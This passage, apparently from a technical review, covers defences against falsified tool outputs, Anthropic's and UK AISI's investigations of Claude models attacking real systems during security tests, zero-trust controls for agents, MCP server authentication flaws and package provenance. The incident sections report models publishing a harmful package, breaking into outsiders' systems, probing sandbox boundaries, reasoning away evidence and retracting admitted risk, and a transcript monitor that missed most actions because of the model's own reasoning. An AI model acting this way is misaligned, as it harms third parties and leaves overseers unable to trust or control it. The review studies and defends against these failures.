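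*ToolGate* (2026) tested models that interpret pictures. When a tool falsely reported that an object was absent, the probability the models gave to seeing the object fell from nearly 1 to 0.142. Telling them to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised it only to 0.461.

Zhan and colleagues tested two defences with POTEMKIN. One was their version of spotlighting, a prompt that tells the agent to scrutinise tool outputs. The other was a filter that rejects text that is statistically unusual according to a language model. Both stopped the citation traps completely and reduced the damage from false passages, but agents became so cautious that they completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The filter's false-alarm rate was 100% at its default setting and still 70% at a looser one.

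Agents respond better when they get a clear signal that a particular call has failed, which a falsified output doesn't give. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied 2,100 runs with faulty tools and found that agents mostly admitted failure after outright refusals from the tools, but gave confident false answers in up to 38% of runs after receiving partial data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that adding one sentence to the prompt that gave the agent a way to report a failure cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

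Dip and colleagues separated the effect of a warning from the effect of permission to give no answer. Their harness checked each count with extra queries. For example, the number of human samples taken from blood plus the number taken from elsewhere must equal the total number of human samples. If the counts didn't add up, the harness warned the agent. Across seven open models, the warnings barely reduced wrong answers. Agents became less confident, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave a number.

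Results improved greatly when the prompt also let the agent answer that the count could not be determined, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The most reliable method was to have the harness withhold any count that failed the check. On three versions of GPT-5.6, this reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

| Defence | Study | False outputs accepted or attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed or answered correctly, before and after |
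|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to compare search results with own knowledge | Yang and colleagues | 75.4% → 67.6% | 94.2% → 90.9% |
| Prompt to verify conflicting search results | Yang and colleagues | 75.4% → 70.0% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Prompt to scrutinise outputs | Zhan and colleagues | 41% → 14% | 83% → 54% |
| Filter for unusual text | Zhan and colleagues | 41% → 22% | 83% → 48% |
| Classifier that detects risky tool use | Zhang and colleagues | 40.4% → 28.7% | 56.5% → 48.9%, during attacks |
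| Warning after a failed check | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 70.1% | 84.9% → 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to give no answer | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 18.2% | 84.9% → 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the result | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 1.7% | 84.9% → 84.9% |

The last three rows show that evidence about a particular output helps more than general suspicion, but that agents may not use it unless software forces them to. Withholding a false count doesn't supply the right one, and the agents in these tests mostly reported that they couldn't determine the answer. The check was designed for faulty services, not attackers. Someone who controls every reply can make the false counts add up, and the harness will then release them.

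### What caution costs

Extra checking takes time, and it helps only if the second check returns correct data. Tao and Yin let agents attempt each task twice after a single false output. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt and in all of them with an ordinary second attempt. Instructions to verify the first answer did no better than simply trying again. The second attempt raised the average time from 17 to 36 seconds. In a separate test on 24 tasks, agents nearly always recovered when the second check returned correct data, but never when the attacker had falsified that data too.

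Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings in untrusted content could make agents withhold legitimate actions, and that prompts that put caution first could make this worse. Models have also doubted genuine systems when no attacker was involved.

The value of a warning depends on how often outputs are false. The instruction to compare search results with the model's own knowledge prevented 7.8 adoptions of a false answer per 100 false results, and lost 3.3 correct answers per 100 genuine ones. If those two outcomes matter equally, the instruction does more good than harm only when more than about 30% of results are false. That threshold is lower when a false result could do far more harm than a lost answer, such as when the agent is about to install software or send money.

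## When an agent mistakes real systems for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real tool outputs as fake. In 2026, some Claude models did this during security tests and attacked real organisations' systems, believing they were part of an exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, and the company found a fourth in August. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, to measure their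 capabilities.

### Genuine certificates taken for fakes

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on the real PyPI. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a server's identity) behind its connections. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

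The certificate authorities were genuine, but Mythos 5 was relying on its memory of their names. A networking library decides whether to trust an authority by following signatures back to a list of trusted roots. An unfamiliar authority might indicate a test network, but it might also belong to a company proxy or be one that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

The date was even weaker evidence. Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026, so a correct clock would have shown 2026 whether the model was on the real internet or in a simulation. But a model's training data ends before people start using it, which may make the present look like an invented future.

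PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. Even so, the model gained access to one company's live database. It mistook the scanners that installed its package for scripted actors in the exercise.

Certificates can also lead a model to mistake a simulation for a real system. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a simulator with no internet access invented every tool output. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded from the details of an invented certificate that it must be connected to the real GitHub. In both cases the model was judging text about a certificate, which can look the same whether or not any software has checked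 one.

### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic said the models' belief that the systems were simulated was arguably reasonable, because the prompts had misinformed them. The main evidence that the models believed this was their written reasoning.

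Anthropic revised this explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but now also blamed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

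In one experiment behind the revision, researchers showed each tool output from Mythos 5's run, by itself, to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address the question the other 27%.

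The comparison is uneven because only the separate instances had to answer a direct question. But the original model still took a position most of the time, and that position was nearly always wrong.

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share had fallen close to zero, even though it had seen more signs in the meantime that the internet was real.

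Pressing the model on its doubts rarely made it more careful. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. When challenged after admitting some risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

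Anthropic also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity, and found some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. The company considers these results inconclusive.

### What made the models stop

To test what would have changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic edited the recorded run and let the model continue from there. Researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays.

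A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet had much more effect. After reading it, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in its incident. It recognised that it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real therefore made little difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference.

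| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model carried on, without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems it could use, just before its next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the real company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
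| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The reminder lost much of its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. If the same happens in other long tasks, stating a rule once at the start may not be enough.

### A model that tested its surroundings

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down partway through the exercise, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it then ran tests to check whether the internet was real and reasoned about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens.

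The model confirmed that a certificate authority's fingerprint matched the genuine one, which is a better test than recognising a name. But some replies arrived faster than it thought a real connection would allow, and a well-known public file store seemed to be missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

A separate instance that saw the evidence one piece at a time judged 66% of it to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% for the original model. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. More investigation did not help much, because the model interpreted the results with the same bias.

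The model broke into a third party's system, then noticed a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Giving the model a legitimate way to quit worked better. In one experiment, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if it could explain why a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In every replay, it quit within four turns of finding its target gone. In the fourth incident, by contrast, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working, and the model went on to attack a third party.

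### Newer models and a second investigation

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

These rates don't show how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. The program that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was true in these tests.

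UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, in a test also run without the usual cyber safeguards, but this time with deliberate internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project, whom it called a "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

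Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident in a simulator. Mythos 5 resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. With enough of these, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

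This qualifies Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original attack. The placement of the information may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas UK AISI put the clarifications in a summary that the model read before up to 50 more turns.

The UK researchers also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was again based on the 2026 date. In another, Mythos 5 treated agreement among several independent sources as a sign of a high-quality fake. An agent that reasons this way can't use a second source to confirm that something is real.

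In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are far below the roughly 30% Anthropic found, partly because UK AISI's figures cover only this last stage of one kind of attack. But the newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

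Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure. Anthropic also left out some exercises from the final version of Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now considers this omission a mistake.

Most of these findings come from the company that made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October,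 relies solely on an internal risk report from August, so it is not an independent check on the incident findings.

### Why suspicion is not enough

More suspicion might have helped the agents that accepted false search results, but in these incidents suspicion gave the models a reason to continue. Even correct suspicion did not reliably keep a model within its rules. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It still tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, although the task's rules prohibited attacking outsiders whether or not they were real.

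An agent that doubts a tool's output has good reason not to rely on it, but that doubt does not make it safe to damage the system that sent the output. Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. If that estimate had been accurate, one in 20 such attacks would have hit a real organisation. An agent can avoid this even when it cannot tell whether a system is real, by treating the system as real when deciding what it may harm, while still treating the data it sends as possibly false.

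Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber classifiers on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But the problem also occurs outside security exercises. In simulated software and data engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

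A model's account of its surroundings can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

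## What zero trust offers agents and where it stops

A rule in a prompt works only while the model follows it, and in the security tests some Claude models did not. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request and does not grant access based on network location. Software outside the model decides whether to allow each request, so an agent can't reach a system it has no permission to use, whether or not its reasoning about that system is correct.

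Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and people inside could reach most internal systems. An intruder who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine with little resistance. A group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against this arrangement in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research company Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

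*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description of zero trust. It likens the older approach to airport security, where passengers go through one check and then mingle freely at the gates. Zero trust moves the check as close as possible to each resource, so that passing one check gives access to very little.

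### How the system decides on a request

Three components handle each request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and lets traffic through only on the administrator's command.

Suppose the agent in the library example has read the security notice and wants to change the project's list of dependencies in the company's code store. The enforcement point in front of the code store holds the request. The policy engine checks that this agent may edit this project, that the laptop has its security updates, and that the request fits the agent's usual behaviour. If the engine approves, the administrator issues a credential for the session and the connection opens. If the agent then tries to open the payroll database, the same checks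 block it, even though the agent has already logged in elsewhere.

Nothing in this process checks whether the version number in the agent's change is correct.

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The table applies them to an agent.

| Tenet | What it means for an agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services count as resources | The code store, each MCP server and the model's API need their own access rules | The library's website is a resource too, but the company doesn't control it |
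| All communication is secure, whatever the network | The harness encrypts and authenticates its connections in the office just as it would on hotel Wi-Fi | Encryption protects a false page in transit as well as a true one |
| Access covers one session and only what the task needs | Permission to edit one project gives no access to another | The agent can still install the wrong release in that project |
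| Policy takes account of current circumstances | The policy engine can refuse an agent whose harness is out of date or whose requests are unusual | A request to install 4.1.9 looks ordinary |
| The organisation monitors its own and associated equipment | The company checks its laptops, harnesses and MCP servers for known flaws and altered files | The company can't inspect a supplier's server in the same way, and may not recognise new malware |
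| Authentication and authorisation come before access, and continue during it | An approval from the morning doesn't cover everything the agent does that day | The checks apply to the requester and not to the answer |
| The organisation collects information and uses it to improve security | Logs record each tool call and its result | Someone has to discover by other means that a result was false |

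### What carries over to agents

In 2026, government agencies began to apply these ideas to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) at the end of April, with co-authors including the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) followed in May and focuses on that protocol. Both documents offer advice, and neither measures how much its recommendations reduce harm.

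**Separate identities.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key not on the register. But a coding agent on a laptop often runs under the developer's account, so the company's systems can't distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. If the agent in the library example had its own identity, it could be allowed to edit only one list of dependencies while the developer kept much wider rights.

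Tool servers need identities too. If the agent reads security notices through a company MCP server, the harness should confirm that it has reached that server and not an impostor. But an identity doesn't show that the server's code is safe. A company that had mistakenly approved the fake postmark-mcp package, which secretly copied its users' emails, would have given it a valid identity.

**Mutual authentication.** In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The agencies recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. Companies usually issue these certificates from their own private authority. If the harness accepts only that authority for internal servers, an attacker who breaks into a public authority, as happened at DigiNotar, can't use it to impersonate those servers.

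This protects the agent's connection to the code store, but not its connection to the library's website, because the library project publishes its notices for everyone and has no reason to ask readers for certificates. The protection also doesn't apply to local MCP servers, which don't use TLS.

Mutual TLS lets each side verify who is at the other end while they are connected, but it leaves no signature on the messages for a third party to check afterwards. The agencies therefore go too far when they say it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. The NSA suggests signing sensitive MCP messages themselves and adding expiry times, so that an attacker can't alter a message or reuse an old one.

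**Short-lived, narrow credentials.** The agent in the library example has to download a public package and edit one project, so it doesn't need cloud keys or the right to publish packages. Its credential should cover only that project and expire when the job is done. The Sha1-Hulud worm, which infected Postman's MCP server, spread by publishing infected packages with its victims' credentials. It couldn't have published anything from this agent's environment unless it could also reach the developer's own credentials. The narrow scope matters more here than the short lifetime, because malware can use a stolen credential within seconds.

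The agencies give a similar example, in which a company lets an update agent write to almost any file on its computers. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Developers can't easily know in advance how narrow an agent's permissions should be. If release 4.2.1 turns out to be incompatible with another library, the agent may need to change code or open websites that nobody expected. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to define the least privilege an agent needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable". The developer can grant broad permissions at the start, or the agent can stop and ask for more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners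 favour stopping. They say agents should never change their own privileges, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval.

The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed web addresses and methods of access. For the library update, the list might contain the project's website, the package registry, the code store and the model provider. If the agent followed a hidden instruction to send the developer's files to a stranger's server, the proxy would block the connection.

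Some permitted destinations are very broad, though. A package registry is one destination, but anyone can publish code there, so the company also needs a list of approved packages and versions. Many coding agents also need GitHub, which Sha1-Hulud used to publish the credentials it stole. The router experiments showed the same weakness, since a simulated attacker who knew about the allowlist got every altered call past it.

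The proxy can usually see which domain an encrypted connection is going to, but not the full web address or the HTTP method. To filter on those, it has to decrypt the traffic, which carries the risks of any decrypting proxy. A company may reasonably decide that a list of domains is enough.

A list also has to be in force. The restriction on internet access in Anthropic's security tests was not.

**Logging.** The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The joint guidance adds that agents should have no write access to the logs. If the library project announces next week that someone had altered its notice, the company can find out which agents read the page that day and which projects they changed. A hash may not be enough to identify the altered page, because even a new date in the footer changes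 the hash. Keeping the text makes it easier to see what the agent was told. The harness can also log the result of each certificate check.

### Open questions at NIST

Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April 2026 on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They made no recommendations but asked basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should last beyond a single task, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them.

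The proposed project would concentrate on agents inside organisations, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. At first, it would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. One of its areas of interest, tracking where prompts and input data came from, is closer to the problem of falsified outputs. A policy could then consider their origin before an agent acts. In the library example, the policy might treat a version number from an unknown website differently from one in the company's own records.

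### How far practice lags

Many MCP servers on the public internet don't check who is calling them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for public MCP servers in May 2026 or earlier with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake.

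Of the working servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or API key, the kind of long-lived secret the joint guidance advises against. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access to an account.

An open server can be reasonable when it has little to protect, such as one that returns weather forecasts or a library's public security notices. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

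The researchers then tested the OAuth servers for flaws. Their tests required servers that let new client programs register automatically, and 1,118 did. Removing duplicates, servers that didn't work, servers open only to a company's own staff, and some others left 119, and every one had at least one flaw. The researchers confirmed 325 flaws after discarding 54 false alarms from their software.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
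|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client program with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| The server accepts logins without a sound one-time secret that ties the login to the program that started it | 81 (68.1%) |
| The approval page doesn't show where the login result will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |

OAuth sends proof of the user's approval to the return address. If attackers can register their own address and persuade a user to approve the login, they may gain access to that user's account. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

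The figure of 119 out of 119 does not mean that every OAuth server is flawed. Those servers make up about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the selection favoured ones that strangers could register with. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and these may well be safer. The finding that two fifths of servers had no authentication rests on a much larger sample, but both findings cover only servers that the search engines could find, which excludes those on private networks.

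Zhou and colleagues tested whether a server could identify the caller. They assumed that the servers were honest and that TLS worked, so even perfect results would be little evidence about falsified outputs. Failure to identify the caller could still lead to falsified outputs indirectly, because someone who takes over a user's account could alter documents that the user's agent reads later. The researchers didn't test this because they stopped before touching real users' data.

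The gap extends beyond weak authentication. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared known attacks on MCP with the defences proposed by academics and companies, and grouped both by the part of the system that would have to act. It found that most defences concentrated on tools, with persistent gaps in protection for the software that runs the agent, the network connections and the supply of server code. These are three of the places where an attacker could falsify a tool output.

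### When the requester needs protection

Zero trust is mainly a way to protect resources from the people and programs that request them. Rose and colleagues give its goal as preventing unauthorised access to data and services. In their basic model, a check separates an untrusted requester from a valuable resource.

When an output is falsified, the agent needs protection from what the page contains. The page itself holds nothing to steal, since the library's security notices are public and the agent is allowed to read them.

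Some of the controls do protect the requester. The second tenet requires encryption and server authentication, which stop a hotel router from replacing the page. But suppose an intruder has broken into the library project's web server, as happened at Codecov. The page would still give 4.1.9 as the fixed release, even though the agent has a valid identity, the site is on the list of permitted destinations, its certificate is genuine, and the log records the visit correctly.

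The company can't solve this by extending its own rules to the library project. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, though it may be able to apply some of them to those with whom it has a special relationship. The company could write security requirements into a contract with a supplier, but the volunteers who maintain a free library have signed no such contract.

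Newer guidance from the NSA says that even a vetted tool's output should be treated as untrusted input to the next step. The filters it suggests include length limits, searches for forbidden words, application-specific rules, and checks for hidden instructions. These could catch some prompt injections, but "4.1.9" is short and contains no forbidden words or instructions. A rule that listed the vulnerable releases could reject it, but a company with that list wouldn't need the notice to choose the release.

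The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also focus on malicious instructions when they discuss tool responses. Elsewhere they recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, which addresses false facts but is separate from access control.

### What the policy system itself relies on

The software that enforces zero trust also needs names, certificates and packages. Rose and colleagues list the global system of certificate authorities among the sources a policy engine may use, and note that company devices away from the office may have to use the local network's DNS. They also warn that a compromised policy administrator could allow access that the rules forbid.

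Companies can reduce some of this dependence by running a private certificate authority, which removes the need to trust public ones for internal connections, but they must then protect its keys. If those keys use the P-256 curve that Chrome is about to stop trusting in public authorities, the company may need to replace them as well. Dependence on the security software itself is harder to reduce. Security products are built from packages like other programs, and they often run with wide permissions. The LiteLLM breach, for example, appears to have begun with a compromised security scanner.

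Using AI to enforce policy adds another weakness. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that attackers might trick a software agent that manages security into giving them greater access. The joint guidance nevertheless includes, among its many layers, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. That can catch mistakes, but if both agents read the same false notice, the second may approve the wrong release for the same reason the first chose it. Fixed rules in ordinary software are less flexible, but a persuasive web page can't create an exception to them.

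### Untrusted observations inside the loop

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue that the problem goes deeper than access control. The OODA loop is a model of decision-making that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot observes, orients (makes sense of the observations), decides and acts, then starts again. An agent goes through a similar loop each time it reads a tool output and chooses its next action.

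In his model, Boyd assumed that observations were mostly sound. Enemies could jam or evade a radar, but physics limited how they could do it, whereas anyone can write false text. An agent that searches the web deliberately brings strangers' text into its loop, because that's where the useful information is. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that preventing a model's own errors isn't enough. A model could interpret every page correctly and still reach a corrupted result if the pages were false.

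Raghavan and Schneier write that the observation layer "lacks authentication and integrity". That is too broad for the agents described here, because TLS and package hashes provide some of both. But these checks do not cover the meaning of the text. They accept that developers can add checksums and signatures, and ask how anyone could "sign semantics". A signature on the security notice could show who approved its wording, but not whether the notice is correct.

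They also claim that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. They argue that an intelligent agent must slowly check everything it reads to be secure, and a fast agent has no time for that. They don't measure this trade-off, and it probably doesn't hold for every task. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a few extra queries let the harness catch most of the false counts, but that check worked for only one kind of fact, and nobody has a similar one for arbitrary text from the web.

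The best reply to Raghavan and Schneier is that an agent doesn't have to be right every time if its mistakes can't do much damage. Rose and colleagues make the equivalent point about stolen accounts. An attacker with a stolen account can still use whatever that account is allowed to use, but can't move freely through the rest of the network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to use them only for low-risk tasks, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Unlike warnings and extra training, these limits still work when the agent has noticed nothing wrong.

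Raghavan and Schneier's argument is compatible with this reply, because they allow that a system can be both fast and secure if its designers deliberately limit what it can do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how useful such an agent would be. An agent that may only suggest updates can do little harm by itself, but a developer has to review every suggestion. An agent that installs updates unattended saves more work but can do more damage. Designers can reduce this tradeoff by restricting which actions untrusted data may influence, instead of limiting every action equally.

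Narrow permissions limit how far an error spreads, but they don't prevent harm within the task. In the library example, they would keep a misled agent away from the company's other projects, its cloud accounts and its published packages. The agent could still install version 4.1.9 in the project it was asked to fix, which would leave that project vulnerable.

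## What signatures and provenance records prove

To limit what untrusted data can influence, a company needs software that can identify where the data came from. Provenance is a verifiable record of where software or data came from and how it was produced. Package registries now publish these records for many releases, but websites, model providers and other live services rarely attach anything similar to their responses.

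### One package, from source to disk

Suppose the library in the example is an npm package whose source is on GitHub, the code-hosting service that owns npm. To release version 4.2.1, the maintainers mark a commit, a saved state of the source code. This starts a workflow, a script that GitHub runs on a fresh machine to build the package file and upload it to npm.

The simplest way to check that file is to compare its hash, or digest, with the expected one. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. But a hash doesn't show who made the file. If the registry supplies both the file and the expected hash, someone who controls the registry can change both.

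A lock file keeps the expected hash on the developer's side, but it lists the old release and the agent is requesting a new one. The installer has to take the hash of 4.2.1 from the registry the first time, so the lock file protects only later installations of that release. Pinning a version number without a hash is weaker, since it relies on npm to enforce its rule against reusing version numbers. Either kind of pinning also keeps a project on a vulnerable release until somebody changes the pin, as the developer has asked the agent to do.

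A signature also identifies the signer, who computes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. npm signs each package's name, version and hash, so a user can confirm that a file came from npm even if a company's own cache delivered it. But npm signs everything it publishes, including malware it hasn't yet detected. npm introduced these signatures in 2022 with a P-256 key, the kind that Chrome will stop trusting in certificate authorities. If attackers learned to forge the signatures, a hash saved in a lock file would still expose a changed file, because comparing hashes involves no keys.

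Maintainers can sign their own releases too, but people lose long-lived keys or have them stolen, and users seldom know which key to expect. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, developers don't need long-lived keys. When the workflow for 4.2.1 runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the commit. The workflow creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that names the workflow and expires after ten minutes. The workflow signs its statement and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log similar to those for web certificates.

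The signed statement is an attestation in the in-toto format. It identifies the package file by its hash and records the build service that produced it, the source repository and commit, and the build settings. The same format can carry other claims, such as the result of a code review. The in-toto framework also defines how to verify such claims, as its maintainers explain on the SLSA website.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a user can rely on these records. Build Level 1 requires provenance to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At Level 3, the service must also keep builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from the code it is building. In an analysis of an attack in May, SLSA (2026) explains that users rely on every developer who can influence the build at Level 2, and on the company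 that runs the build service at Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

GitHub's identity token can also replace the maintainers' publishing password, which is called trusted publishing. The maintainers register a repository and a workflow file with npm. When the workflow uploads a release, npm compares the token with the registration and issues a credential that expires within minutes. When trusted publishing launched in July 2025, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept releases only from the registered workflow. But according to npm's current documentation, older publishing tokens keep working until the maintainers disallow them, so someone who has stolen one may still be able to publish.

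| Record | What it covers | Who makes it | Who checks it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in the lock file | The package file | The developer's installer; nobody signs it | The installer, every time | The file is the same as at the first installation |
| Registry signature | Name, version and hash | npm | Anyone who runs npm's signature audit | npm published this file under this name and version |
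| Identity token | The running workflow | GitHub | npm, at upload | The upload came from the registered workflow |
| Provenance | Hash, repository, commit and workflow | The workflow, with a certificate from Sigstore | Anyone who runs the audit, or a company's policy software | The named workflow signed for this file |

An agent that installs a package has usually checked only its hash, because the signature audit is a separate step. Missing provenance is weak evidence of an attack. npm doesn't generate provenance for packages built from private repositories or on CircleCI, one of the three build services it supports. Maintainers can also switch it off.

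### Why a tool's description does not fix its behaviour

An MCP client can also store a hash of each tool description that the user approves and warn if the description later changes. This catches a server that adds hostile instructions to a description after approval.

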